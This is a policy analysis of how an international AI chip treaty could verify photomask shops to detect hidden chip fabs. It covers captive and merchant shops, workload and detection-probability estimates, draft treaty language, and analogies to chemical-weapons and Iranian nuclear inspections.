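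The verifier could see complete, accurate order books from Tekscend, Photronics and DNP and still learn nothing about this fab. Finding no suspicious orders in them would be good evidence if the state had no domestic shop that could make the critical masks, but it is very weak evidence when the state has one.

Access to the declared domestic shop is therefore more useful than access to another foreign one. The domestic shop's records are less independent, but they cover the masks relevant to the treaty. Inspectors could check the shop's log by comparing the masks it lists with the hours each mask writer ran.

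Inspectors should probably start with the shops that have the best mask writers, even if those shops mostly sell older masks. On present evidence, SMIC's shop would come first, but a merchant shop that installs a similar machine should move up the list before it announces its first advanced order.

Mask shops deliver too quickly for occasional visits to be enough, and even those could be hard to arrange. According to a congressional letter quoted by the House committee, each American visit to check where equipment exported to China has gone needs permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and takes place under escort by Chinese security personnel.

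Foreign records can still help when a Chinese company orders chips abroad, even if it lies about who they are for. According to the committee, TSMC made nearly three million computing chips for the Chinese design company Sophgo, which ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. In October 2024, researchers found one of these chips inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. The customer's name in TSMC's files was misleading, but the mask pattern was presumably correct, and an inspector could have compared it with the chip in the processor. If SMIC makes both the masks and the chips, the only copies of the pattern may be in China.

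### What China still buys abroad

China can make its own masks, but Pan found that its mask makers still relied mainly on imported equipment and materials in 2025. SMIC warns in its half-year report that few suppliers worldwide are qualified to provide some of its important materials, parts, software and core equipment, and that tighter export controls could interrupt its production. The warning covers the whole company and does not mention mask tools, but a mask shop depends on similarly few suppliers.

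Chinese fabs also depend on foreign machines to use the masks. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's share of immersion DUV shipments at 90% and say the machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. The House committee reports that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from major foreign equipment companies. It also says Chinese toolmakers still lag in most of the categories needed for the most advanced chips.

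Masks are unlikely to be the main limit on SMIC's output of AI chips. Printing a critical layer several times uses more scanner hours on every wafer, but the mask shop makes the extra masks only once for each design, apart from spares and replacements. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a DUV-only fab needs 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They cite yields (the share of chips that work) as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process. Low yields waste wafers and scanner time, but they don't require a larger mask set. China could therefore be largely self-sufficient in DUV masks while its chip production remained small and dependent on foreign equipment.

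China's dependence on foreign machines is less useful to a verifier once the machines are in the country. The committee cites a Financial Times report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. A mask shop could try to keep an old mask writer running in a similar way, although its precision would be harder to improve. A verifier could learn from the original seller's records when the writer arrived and what it could do at the time, but perhaps not where it is now.

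Blanks are different because a shop has to keep buying them. As long as China imports the blanks for its critical masks, a foreign supplier will have a recent record of how many each buyer received, though a shop could stockpile blanks or pass some to an undeclared shop. If Chinese suppliers replaced the imports, there would no longer be a foreign record of new purchases, even if every mask writer in the country were still foreign-made.

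## Would a hidden fab need its own mask shop, and could inspectors find it?

A hidden fab needs masks before it can print anything, but it doesn't have to own the shop that makes them. Rapidus has produced a 2 nm prototype without announcing a mask shop of its own. A hidden fab could likewise get its masks from a shop that already exists, and inspectors would then have no second secret site to find.

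Suppose a large industrial state has signed a treaty limiting AI chip production, and the verifier suspects that the state has an undeclared fab. The state has its own chip industry and at least one declared mask shop that can make advanced DUV masks. The verifier has satellite images and some intelligence, and may inspect declared fabs and mask shops.

The suspected fab probably prints with DUV, because only ASML sells EUV machines and an unexplained one would be conspicuous. DUV is also good enough for a serious violation. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China's several hundred DUV machines to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026 (a die is a single chip before packaging).

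### Four places the masks could come from

| Source of the masks | Is there a second secret site? | Evidence it could leave | What inspectors would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop inside the fab building | No | Purchases of a mask writer, inspection machines and blanks | Find the fab |
| A separate undeclared shop | Yes | The same purchases, plus another building and its staff | Find either site |
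| A declared captive shop | No | Writer hours, blanks and masks that the shop cannot explain | Audit a shop they already know |
| A merchant shop | No, if it is declared | An order, the pattern data, a payment and a delivery address | Read the merchant's order book |

If the mask shop is inside the fab building, inspectors who find the fab will also find the shop. The shop's equipment might make them suspicious before then. Fabs don't ordinarily need mask writers, so a mask writer that belongs to no declared mask shop or laboratory suggests that an undeclared shop exists, though not where it is.

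A mask shop next door to the fab is a similar case. Satellite images would show it as a second building, but a track might connect it to the fab, as with SMIC's two buildings, and the two would probably share guards, a gate and a power line. Almost any clue that led inspectors to one would lead them to the other.

A hidden fab gives inspectors a second secret site to look for only if its masks come from a separate, undeclared shop. A state might have such a shop because it serves several fabs, or because an old one was available. Chipmakers have sold or closed many mask shops, so inspectors could start with a list of those shops and their former staff. Deliveries from the shop to the fab would be a poor clue because a mask set is so small.

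If the masks come from the declared captive shop, inspectors already know where it is and have to determine whether it made masks it didn't list. This is easier for a continuing program than for a single job. One extra mask set is about 1% of the output of a shop that makes 10,000 masks a year, but a program that needed 540 masks a year (the number estimated below) would take more than 5%, or about 20 days of the whole shop's work.

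Inspectors would have more trouble if the hidden fab printed a chip that the state had already declared. The captive shop could then make another copy of a permitted mask set and describe it as a replacement. Inspectors could ask to see the worn or broken mask that each new one replaced.

A merchant mask shop's order records are probably the best evidence of a hidden fab, provided inspectors can read them and the shop is under the jurisdiction of a different government from the fab.

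A hidden fab might also start with masks made before the treaty. Inspectors would then have no new order to trace, so the verifier should count existing masks for AI chips when the treaty takes effect. Masks wear out, so an old set would only delay the fab's need for a mask shop.

A state has little reason to build a secret mask shop if its declared shop can make the masks unobserved. Close inspection of the declared shop gives it much more reason, so a second secret site is more likely under a strict treaty than under a lax one. If inspectors audited every declared shop and found no extra masks, they would have to take the possibility of an undeclared shop more seriously.

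### How large would the shop be?

Nvidia's H100 needed 89 masks, so 90 is a fair guess for an AI chip. Suppose the hidden fab makes three designs and uses two complete mask sets for each in a year, because masks wear out and engineers correct mistakes. Its mask shop has to make 3 × 90 × 2 = 540 masks a year. If each takes 12 hours to write, they need 6,480 hours on a mask writer. A year has 8,760 hours, so one writer would be busy 74% of the time.

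The 12 hours is an assumption, but Photronics sometimes has only 24 hours to make the first masks of a set. Writing those masks must take well under a day, because the shop also has to prepare the data and etch, clean and inspect the plates in that time. The finest masks in a set may take longer to write, and the coarse ones less.

The last column of this table assumes that a writer is available for 80% of the year, or 7,008 hours, to allow for maintenance.

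| Average time to write a mask | Hours for 540 masks | Share of one writer's year | Writers needed at 80% availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3,240 | 37% | 1 |
| 12 hours | 6,480 | 74% | 1 |
| 18 hours | 9,720 | 111% | 2 |
| 24 hours | 12,960 | 148% | 2 |

Failed masks would add to the work. If one mask in five failed, the shop would have to write 675 to get 540 good ones. At 12 hours each, that would take 8,100 hours, more than one writer could manage at 80% availability. An inexperienced shop might spoil more. One or two writers is a reasonable estimate, and a state that could not risk a breakdown would want two even if one could handle the load.

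Three designs may be too many for a secret program. A fab that made one chip design from one mask set would need 90 masks, which one mask writer could finish in 45 days. The writer would then sit idle for most of the year, apart from making replacements and test masks. A commercial chipmaker would struggle to justify that waste, but a government paying for a secret fab might not care.

The mask shop's workload would hardly shrink if the fab made fewer chips. About 65 chips of 800 square millimeters fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. If half of them work, the fab needs about 3,100 wafers for 100,000 working chips and about 31,000 for a million. It could print either quantity from the same 90 masks plus replacements.

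Real mask shops are much smaller than the fabs they serve. The table gives the closest public comparisons, with estimates where companies don't publish figures.

| | Mask shop | Fab |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 10,000 m² for Intel's new facility in Santa Clara | About 200,000 m² for SMIC's Shanghai site |
| Cost | $200 million to $500 million for a 45 nm line in about 2013; about $330 million for DNP to bring two multi-beam writers into use | More than $15 billion for Rapidus, which is the government support alone |
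| Staff | About 50 for a small shop (estimate) | Thousands at a large fab |
| Power | Probably well under 10 MW for a small shop (estimate) | Well over 10 MW at a large fab |

The floor areas are roughly comparable at best, because Intel's figure may be the size of the plot and SMIC's site contains more than one fab. Intel's shop will also serve a far larger business than one hidden fab, so a shop with one or two mask writers should need much less space.

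The staff estimate starts from TSMC's mask shop in Phoenix, which has four sections and 12-hour shifts. Running such shifts around the clock, every day, takes about four crews. With two technicians in each section, that makes 32 people, and the engineers needed to prepare data, maintain the machines and fix the process would bring the total to about fifty. That is far fewer than a fab employs, but any one of them might talk. Most would also have trained at an existing mask shop, where former colleagues might notice if several experienced people left at once for an unknown employer.

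A mask shop would probably cost only a few percent of the funding Japan has approved for Rapidus, so the expense would hardly deter a government that could afford the fab.

A shop of this size would also be hard to recognize from above. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 MW, mostly because their cooling equipment is distinctive. In one small test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

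Small mask shops, like small data centers, would be hard to identify by their cooling towers, because large cooling towers are rare on small buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters had one, compared with 3% of the rest. Intel's new mask facility would probably fall in the smaller group, and a full-sized fab in the larger one. A small mask shop needs clean air, chemicals and a steady temperature, but so do drug factories and many laboratories. Inspectors would have to rely more on equipment records and people.

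### How much does a second site add?

Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the hidden fab and a 20% chance of finding a separate mask shop. Both numbers are invented, although the shop's smaller size is a good reason to give it the lower one. If *F* is the chance of finding the fab and *S* the chance of finding the shop, and the two searches are independent, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *F*) × (1 − *S*)

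Inspectors have a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of missing both sites, so they have a 60% chance of finding at least one, ten percentage points more than if there were no mask shop. The next table shows how this increase depends on how hard the fab is to find.

| Chance of finding the fab | With a 5% chance for the shop | With a 20% chance | With a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 36% | 60% |
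| 50% | 52.5% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 81% | 84% | 90% |

If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the mask shop, having it as a second site raises their chance of finding at least one site by 16 points when the fab is very hard to find, but by only 4 points when the fab is easy to find. The second site therefore helps most when the fab is hard to find. A small fab is presumably harder to find than a large one, but it still needs a mask shop of nearly the same size.

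The searches are unlikely to be fully independent. The same ministry might pay for both sites, the same agents might buy their equipment, and the same security service might guard them. A defector from the ministry could reveal both, but if inspectors have no source there, they are more likely to miss both. The total chance of finding at least one site therefore depends on how likely inspectors are to find the shop when the search for the fab has failed. If that chance is 10% instead of 20%, the total is 55%. If the two sites share a building and all their clues, that chance is close to zero, and the total stays near 50%.

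An undeclared mask shop would break the treaty only if the treaty required states to declare mask shops. If it required them to declare only fabs, inspectors who found the shop would still have to trace its masks to the fab. If they succeed 70% of the time, the shop raises the chance of finding the fab by seven percentage points instead of ten, to 57%. Patterns found in the shop could at least show what kind of chip the fab prints and roughly how advanced it is, so the inspectors would know they had a serious case.

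The 60% figure also assumes that a separate shop exists, which inspectors wouldn't know at the start. Suppose they put the chance of a separate shop at 20%, of a shop inside the fab building at 30%, and of masks from a declared shop at 50%. Searching for an undeclared shop then adds two points instead of ten, for a total of 52%.

Audits of the declared shops would do more in this example. If an audit had a 40% chance of catching the extra masks when a declared shop had made them, it would add another ten points, for a total of 62%:

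- The shop inside the fab building contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 points.
- The separate shop contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 points.
- The declared shop contributes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 35 points.

These inputs are guesses too, and a state that expected the audits might avoid its declared shops altogether. The total would then fall back to between 50% and 60%. But the audits would have forced the state to build another shop, buy machines that few companies sell, and find people who could run them. Even DNP took about seven years to go from its first multi-beam writer to a finished process for 3 nm EUV masks. Advanced DUV masks are easier to make, but a new shop would probably still need years. That delay might help the verifier more than a few extra percentage points in the chance of detection.

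*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that good methods should give reliable warning before a state has gained a meaningful advantage. Finding a secret mask shop would give early warning because the shop has to work before the fab can, and DNP's preparations for Rapidus suggest that the lead can be several years. If a secret shop were active for three years before its fab produced many chips, a 20% chance of finding it in that time would amount to about 7% a year.

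Reliability is more of a problem, because a search for small buildings produces false alarms. Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings with cleanrooms, one of which is the secret mask shop, and a screening method flags 1% of the others, or about 50 buildings. If the method has a 20% chance of flagging the real shop, each flagged building has about a 0.4% chance of being it. No state would welcome 50 intrusive visits on those odds. A tip about a missing mask writer or a group of former mask engineers could shorten the list far more than better satellite images would.

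### What researchers say about covert fabs

Researchers who have studied AI treaties mostly think that a secret chip supply chain would be very hard to build. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that this appears very difficult even for a state with ample resources.

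Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centers, partly because the supply chain is narrow and covert data centers may be hard to detect. They also think interviews and whistleblower protection would probably work well, including for checking claims about chip production. These methods might reveal a mask shop with 50 skilled employees even if satellites missed it.

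MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes the chip supply chain as relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. It adds that China's own emerging supply chain makes some notable AI chips. That is a large exception, because a state with its own supply chain could divert machines, people and materials to a hidden fab without copying the whole chain.

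*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades possible measures by how ready the technology is. Monitoring for the construction of new fabs got the highest grade, meaning it faces no technological hurdle. Controls on equipment and materials got a middle grade because they would need significant work. The grades measure whether a method is ready to use, and are little guide to how often it would catch a state that was trying to hide.

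Barnett and colleagues also consider a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, which they think rival states could easily verify independently because chip production is costly, large and fragile. Their argument is stronger for big fabs than for small ones. By the wafer arithmetic above, a fab would need only about 260 wafers a month to make 100,000 large AI chips in a year at a 50% yield. At a 20% yield, the lowest that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's 5 nm process, it would need about 640. Even a small advanced fab needs many different machines and a lot of expertise, so the difficulty of the process is probably a better protection against a hidden fab than the size of the building.

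Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from both the complexity and the size of fabs that covert ones cannot make frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to in the next few years. They expect this to change if dangerous AI systems come to need less computing power, because smaller and simpler fabs would then be enough for a violation. In that case they recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

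They also expect data centers to become an urgent problem before fabs do. They argue that, at any given level of computing power, a covert fab would remain larger and easier to detect than the data center using its chips. However, they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and a state that ran its own inspections could fail to report a fab it knew about.

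The AI Futures Project has modeled covert projects as part of Plan A, its proposal for a deal between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centers and the rest can be traced through customer records. That figure doesn't measure the chance of finding a hidden fab, whose chips would have no sales records. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the modeling of covert projects a current best guess and says that many team members had different intuitions about it.

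Real concealed projects are a useful check on these judgments. OODA Loop's *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West* summarizes a December 2025 Reuters investigation into a prototype EUV machine that Chinese scientists completed in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers built it using parts from older ASML machines and worked under false names.

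The project stayed out of public view while the engineers worked on the prototype and for most of a year after they finished it. Foreign intelligence services may have known earlier. One machine under test is also much less than a working fab, which has to run many kinds of equipment every day. But the project was probably closer in size to a small mask shop than to a fab, so it is some evidence that a state can keep a technical project of that size secret for a while. It also suggests that ASML's sales records may eventually not cover every EUV machine.

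Nuclear inspections have a longer record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the strongest verification system in each of three kinds of treaty has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. These systems may still have missed violations that nobody has discovered yet. The paper also finds that weaker predecessors missed some major violations. The most notable of these predecessors was a system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which focused on the facilities that states had declared. A chip treaty that let inspectors visit only declared fabs and mask shops would have a similar weakness.

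### Do these judgments depend on masks?

Masks play little part in published arguments that covert fabs are difficult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests starting monitoring with high-bandwidth memory, logic-chip fabs, packaging, testing, server assembly and EUV machines. Barnett and colleagues give EUV machines and silicon wafers as examples of equipment and materials to control. They don't mention mask writers or mask blanks, though both would fit that description.

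Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight treaty proposals into categories. Three of the proposals include inspections of chip fabs, and two include export controls on fab equipment. None of the categories is specific to masks, but they are broad enough that a proposal could mention masks within one of them.

Whether the need for masks makes a secret fab much harder to build depends on the state. A state with no mask industry would have to learn to make advanced masks as well as advanced chips, or find a supplier willing to keep quiet. That would be another serious obstacle, so the published judgments, if anything, understate the difficulty for such a state. For a state whose own firms already make 7 nm masks, as SMIC almost certainly does in China, masks would be one of the easier parts of the project, so the estimate that a secret fab there would be difficult has to rest on other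 obstacles.

If a fab can make AI chips with DUV, a complete list of EUV machines would not reveal it. Memory and packaging are bigger obstacles to a hidden program. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory that an advanced AI chip needs, and they found no current alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at a comparable scale or yield. A hidden program would have to divert these parts from declared suppliers, make them in secret, or settle for weaker chips.

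Each of these needs could create another site for inspectors to find, and some would be easier to find than a mask shop. A memory fab is a large plant, and the finished chips have to run in a data center that needs power and cooling. Suppose inspectors had an independent 40% chance of finding one of these other sites, again an invented number. With a 50% chance of finding the fab, they would have a 70% chance of finding at least one site. Adding a separate mask shop with a 20% chance of being found would raise that to 76%, a gain of six points instead of the earlier ten.

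## What a treaty can require of production that never leaves the company

In November 2025 researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip plants and of "key inputs" to chip production. It would track every new AI chip until it was installed in a declared data center, and try to stop anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. Monitoring would run from fabrication through assembly. The drafters give EUV machines as their example of a key input and do not mention masks.

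A mask that a fab buys from a merchant is plainly an input, but one that a chipmaker makes next door to its own fab is harder to classify. The company could argue that inputs come from outside, and that fabrication begins only when the first wafer goes into the line. The article would then not cover its mask shop. The drafters left the definition of a production facility and the monitoring methods to a future annex, so they could close this gap without changing the article.

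### If the annex listed mask shops

Listing mask shops would make an undeclared one a violation in itself. It would also bring them under paragraph 2 of the article, which halts AI chip production at any facility that the technical body cannot monitor. If a mask shop were halted, a fab it supplied could go on printing with the masks it already had, but it would get no masks for new designs and eventually no replacements. Halting a shop like Intel's, which serves fabs in several countries, would be a strong penalty, and an expensive one if the technical body was merely slow to install its instruments.

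Paragraph 3 has the technical body oversee the closing or conversion of a monitored plant. Such oversight would have been useful in Vermont, where GlobalFoundries gave up mask making and its tools went to other plants. Inspectors could have kept monitoring until they knew where each mask writer had gone.

The rules on sales would need more care. Article II defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. It lists lithography as an example, but a mask writer makes masks rather than chips, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it counts. Masks might count too, because scanners use them to print AI chips. If they did, every transfer of a mask, even within one country, would need consensus on the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Intel would need China's consent for each mask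 it sent from Oregon to Ireland, and a merchant with 24 hours to deliver a mask would miss its deadline.

A better annex would treat mask writers and masks differently. A shop buys a mask writer only once every several years, so it could wait for approval. Masks could follow the draft's rule for finished AI chips, which members may sell to one another with a presumption of approval as long as the technical body tracks them. The annex should also define mask writers by what they can draw. The draft doesn't restrict trade between members in equipment for other advanced chips, so without that definition a buyer could claim that a mask writer was for car electronics.

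Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its fabs, is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States. The MIRI researchers suggest a similar arrangement for chips. It would have to name mask shops as well as fabs.

Under Article III, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that another state finds suspicious. The Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block a visit to a suspected mask shop on its own soil. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on the routine access the treaty gave them to declared shops.

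*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a more detailed scheme for tracking AI chips, but it also leaves out masks. To find undeclared fabs, it suggests using satellites and other national intelligence, challenge inspections, and monitoring of what fab suppliers sell. Those sales records would include a merchant's masks but not a captive shop's, because a captive shop has no sales. For declared fabs, it suggests putting instruments on the machines, comparing the building with its declared plan to find secret rooms, and constantly checking the gates.

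The instruments and the plan checks would suit a mask shop well, but gate checks would not, because a mask fits in a briefcase. The MIRI researchers cite gate checks under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at a former missile plant weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile.

### Genuine chips and declared chips

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford address a different problem in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, which is how to check that a chip is what its designers intended and that nobody has tampered with it. They call this hardware integrity. They examine attacks from design through manufacturing and conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips where an attack would do the most harm. They also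 propose neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect privacy.

A check on masks could serve both the treaty and the chipmaker. An altered mask puts the same fault into every chip the fab prints with it, so a chipmaker has its own reasons to want proof that its masks are intact. But a secret AI chip can match its design perfectly, so a system that only certified chips as genuine would pass it.

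Tiers carry over more easily. A treaty could require close checks on the critical masks for large processors and ask only for a list of the coarse ones. The tiers would have to apply to whole designs as well as to individual masks, or a company could avoid the strict checks by describing an AI chip as something less important.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral methods, such as satellite images, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps to demonstrate its own compliance. A captive mask shop requires mostly cooperative methods, because little that matters about it is visible from outside. The paper also lists proving a negative among the main difficulties of verification. A company can prove that it made a particular mask by showing it to inspectors, but it has no comparable way to prove that it made no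 others.

### Chemicals that never leave the plant

Chemical inspectors have faced a similar problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 includes agents such as sulfur mustard, which have few peaceful uses, while industry makes many Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. States must declare sites that make more than certain amounts of these chemicals. But a factory may produce a listed chemical in one step and use it up in the next, without storing or selling it. Diplomats call this "captive use", and for years it was unclear whether the rules counted it as production.

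The convention's members settled the question for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in *Understanding of the Concept of “Captive Use”* (2004), a document of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. They decided that production includes any intermediate, by-product or waste that a plant makes and consumes within one manufacturing sequence, provided that the chemical is stable enough to extract, even if nobody extracts it in normal operation. States had until 1 January 2005 to apply this to Schedule 2 and until 1 January 2006 for Schedule 3.

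A year later the OPCW's *Understanding Relating to the Concept of “Captive Use”* (2005) extended the same definition to Schedule 1. The decision left the existing thresholds in place:

| Chemicals | Yearly amount above which a site must declare | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, for research, medicine or drugs, outside a state's single small-scale facility | 100 g, with a ceiling of 10 kg per facility | Production |
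| Schedule 2, Part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | Production, processing or consumption |
| Schedule 2, Part A, others | 100 kg | Production, processing or consumption |
| Schedule 2, Part B | 1 tonne | Production, processing or consumption |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | Production |

For Schedule 2, a site must declare if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to pass it in the next year. For Schedule 3, only the previous year and the next year count.

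The texts of the decisions suggest some reasons why members disagreed, but don't identify which states took which side. The 2004 text includes a warning about "uneven application" of the convention. For instance, a company that drained a chemical into drums might have to declare it, while a competitor that piped the same chemical straight into the next reactor might claim an exemption. Members also considered the economic cost and administrative burden of declarations, and they had not settled how to treat chemicals at low concentrations.

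Members had another objection about Schedule 1. They feared that the production limits might one day restrict legitimate research if they covered chemicals that nobody ever isolated, though the OPCW's scientific advisers knew of no current case of captive use. Members agreed that a state could request a different limit for a particular chemical, and that the Executive Council would have to act on the request by its second regular session afterwards. The issue had appeared in papers that negotiators passed on in 1992, so settling it for all three schedules took thirteen years.

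The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Production of Intermediate Schedule 1 Chemicals* (2012) gives American companies practical instructions. A facility that expects to make more than 100 g of such intermediates in a year must file its first declaration 200 days in advance and becomes subject to inspection. The bureau exempts a "transient intermediate", a chemical so short-lived that it could not be isolated even by dismantling the plant. The bureau too knew of no current cases.

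The principle transfers well to masks. The OPCW's test is whether somebody could remove the product, regardless of any sale, and a mask easily meets this test because it is a solid plate that somebody carries to the fab. A chip treaty could count a mask as produced once the shop has written a pattern on the blank, whether the plate then goes to a customer, to the next building or into the scrap bin. Including scrap matters because a company could otherwise record a good mask as a reject.

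The quantity thresholds used for chemicals would not work for masks. A small amount of a chemical can do only limited harm, but one mask set can print a few chips or a million. If a treaty exempted shops that made fewer than 100 masks a year, a secret shop could make a complete set of 90 for an AI chip and remain exempt. The treaty should therefore require a mask shop to be declared if its machines are capable enough, however few masks it makes.

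Chemicals are also easier to identify than masks. A laboratory can test a sample for sulfur mustard, whose formula is public, without revealing a trade secret. A mask is identified by its pattern, which is what the company most wants to protect. But masks are easier to inspect after production, because a mask can sit in a fab's storage for years, where an inspector can pick it up, whereas a chemical intermediate is used up in the next reaction.

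### Iran's centrifuge workshops

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used surveillance as well as declarations. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and their most critical parts are the rotor tubes and the bellows, which are flexible joints. Iran made these parts in its own workshops for its own machines, so there was no sale to monitor. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the deal froze Iran's capacity to make centrifuges and put the places where it made and stored these parts under continuous surveillance for twenty years. The IAEA, which did the monitoring but was not a party to the deal, called this surveillance one of several voluntary "transparency measures" that Iran had accepted.

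The deal took effect on 16 January 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, so the surveillance should have lasted into the mid-2030s. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then gradually stopped complying.

Somebody sabotaged the workshop at Karaj in June 2021, according to The Independent, and Iran moved the equipment to Natanz. The IAEA at first kept its seals on the machines there, so it could conclude that they were not running. But it could not tell whether a workshop at Esfahan had begun making parts, because Iran refused to hand over the memory cards from the agency's cameras, Crisis Group reported. On 12 April 2022 the IAEA finished installing cameras at Natanz and removed the seals, and Iran announced the next day that production would start. The new cameras recorded the work, but Crisis Group reported that Iran would not release the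 footage until it returned to full compliance with the deal.

Inspectors lost most of their remaining access after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* described the 2015 deal as defunct by November 2026, two months after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. The agency's director general wrote that month that the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's enriched uranium for more than a year, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

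Iran's centrifuge workshops show that a state can accept cameras, at least for some years, inside a plant that makes parts only for the state's own use. But rotors were much easier to monitor than masks would be. The rotors in Iran's most common centrifuge are aluminum tubes 40 cm long and 10.5 cm across, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, and a camera can recognize one by its shape. A camera can't distinguish a six-inch mask for an AI chip from one for a car chip.

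Counting rotor assemblies also limited how many centrifuges Iran could have, because every centrifuge needs its own. A ceiling on masks would put almost no limit on the number of chips. Iran's manufacturing base was also meant to be frozen, so unexplained activity was suspicious. A large mask shop runs day and night on legitimate work, so activity there would not be suspicious in itself.

The memory card problem would be worse for masks. Four mask writers, each taking 12 hours a plate, could draw a 90-mask set in about 11 days, so a two-week gap in the recordings could hide one. A treaty should not leave the only copy of the recordings with the inspected state. The instruments could send encrypted records abroad every day, and the verifier would notice a missing transmission at once, but still could not force the company to switch the instruments back on.

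### Declaring and inspecting the shops

A treaty could apply the same five rules to captive and merchant mask shops, though they would work differently in each.

| Rule | Captive shop | Merchant shop |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The owner lists the shop, its machines and the fabs it serves | The seller lists its plants and machines, and brokers register too |
| Inspection | Instruments on the writers and visits at short notice | The same where one government controls buyer and seller, and lighter checks where a foreign buyer's records agree |
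| Register of masks | An entry for every written plate, including scrap | The same, and the buyer confirms that the mask arrived |
| Design check | Comparison with a customer's file if there is one, and otherwise analysis of the pattern | Comparison with the buyer's file |
| Reporting by sellers | Reports from suppliers of blanks and writers, and from the shop when a mask goes to a fab | The same supplier reports, and one for each shipment of masks |

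A shop half-owned by a chipmaker, such as the one in Dresden, would follow the merchant column for its outside customers and the captive column for that chipmaker.

Declaration is the least burdensome requirement for a company. Intel's and Photronics' mask shops are already easy to find, but a list of machines would reveal to competitors how much a shop can make and how advanced its work is. The treaty body could keep that list confidential. Governments may worry more about security than about trade secrets, because a world list of mask shops would show an enemy where to disrupt a country's chip industry. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using nuclear inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. This concern is weaker for large shops, most of which are already public knowledge, than for small or military ones.

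Inspection exposes more, because a visitor could learn machine settings and yields, or see one customer's mask while checking another's. Inspectors and the company can agree in advance which rooms and instruments a visit will cover. The chemical convention uses such facility agreements. Under India's plan, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, a national authority would negotiate them, coordinate OPCW inspections, check companies' declarations and protect confidential information. For masks, such an authority could belong to the government that the verifier suspects, so international inspectors would need to see the original records as well as the authority's summary.

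Notice periods matter because masks are easy to move. Baker reports that states with the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, must admit inspectors to declared sites within two hours, while the earlier rule allowed 24. In 24 hours, a mask shop could finish a secret mask, move it out and alter the log. Two hours would leave much less time, and an instrument that recorded whenever a mask writer was running would already have logged the job. A company should find this instrument easier to accept than a camera because it would work without revealing the pattern.

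The treaty should make these visits routine. Under its older agreements, the IAEA could request a special inspection of a suspicious site, but Baker found that it rarely did so, because the common view was that it first needed credible evidence of a violation. It did not conduct one in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that news reports said might have held a reactor. Inspectors making a routine visit to a mask shop would need no such evidence. The IAEA also relaxes its checks at declared sites once it is confident that a state has no secret ones, and a chip treaty could offer companies a similar reward.

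### A register of masks

The register would give each mask a serial number and record its layer, the type of light it is used with, the shop that made it, the fab that received it, and any later repair or destruction. It would be far more useful if the treaty also barred fabs from loading unregistered masks. An inspector who found an unregistered mask beside a scanner would then have evidence of a violation without having to understand the chip.

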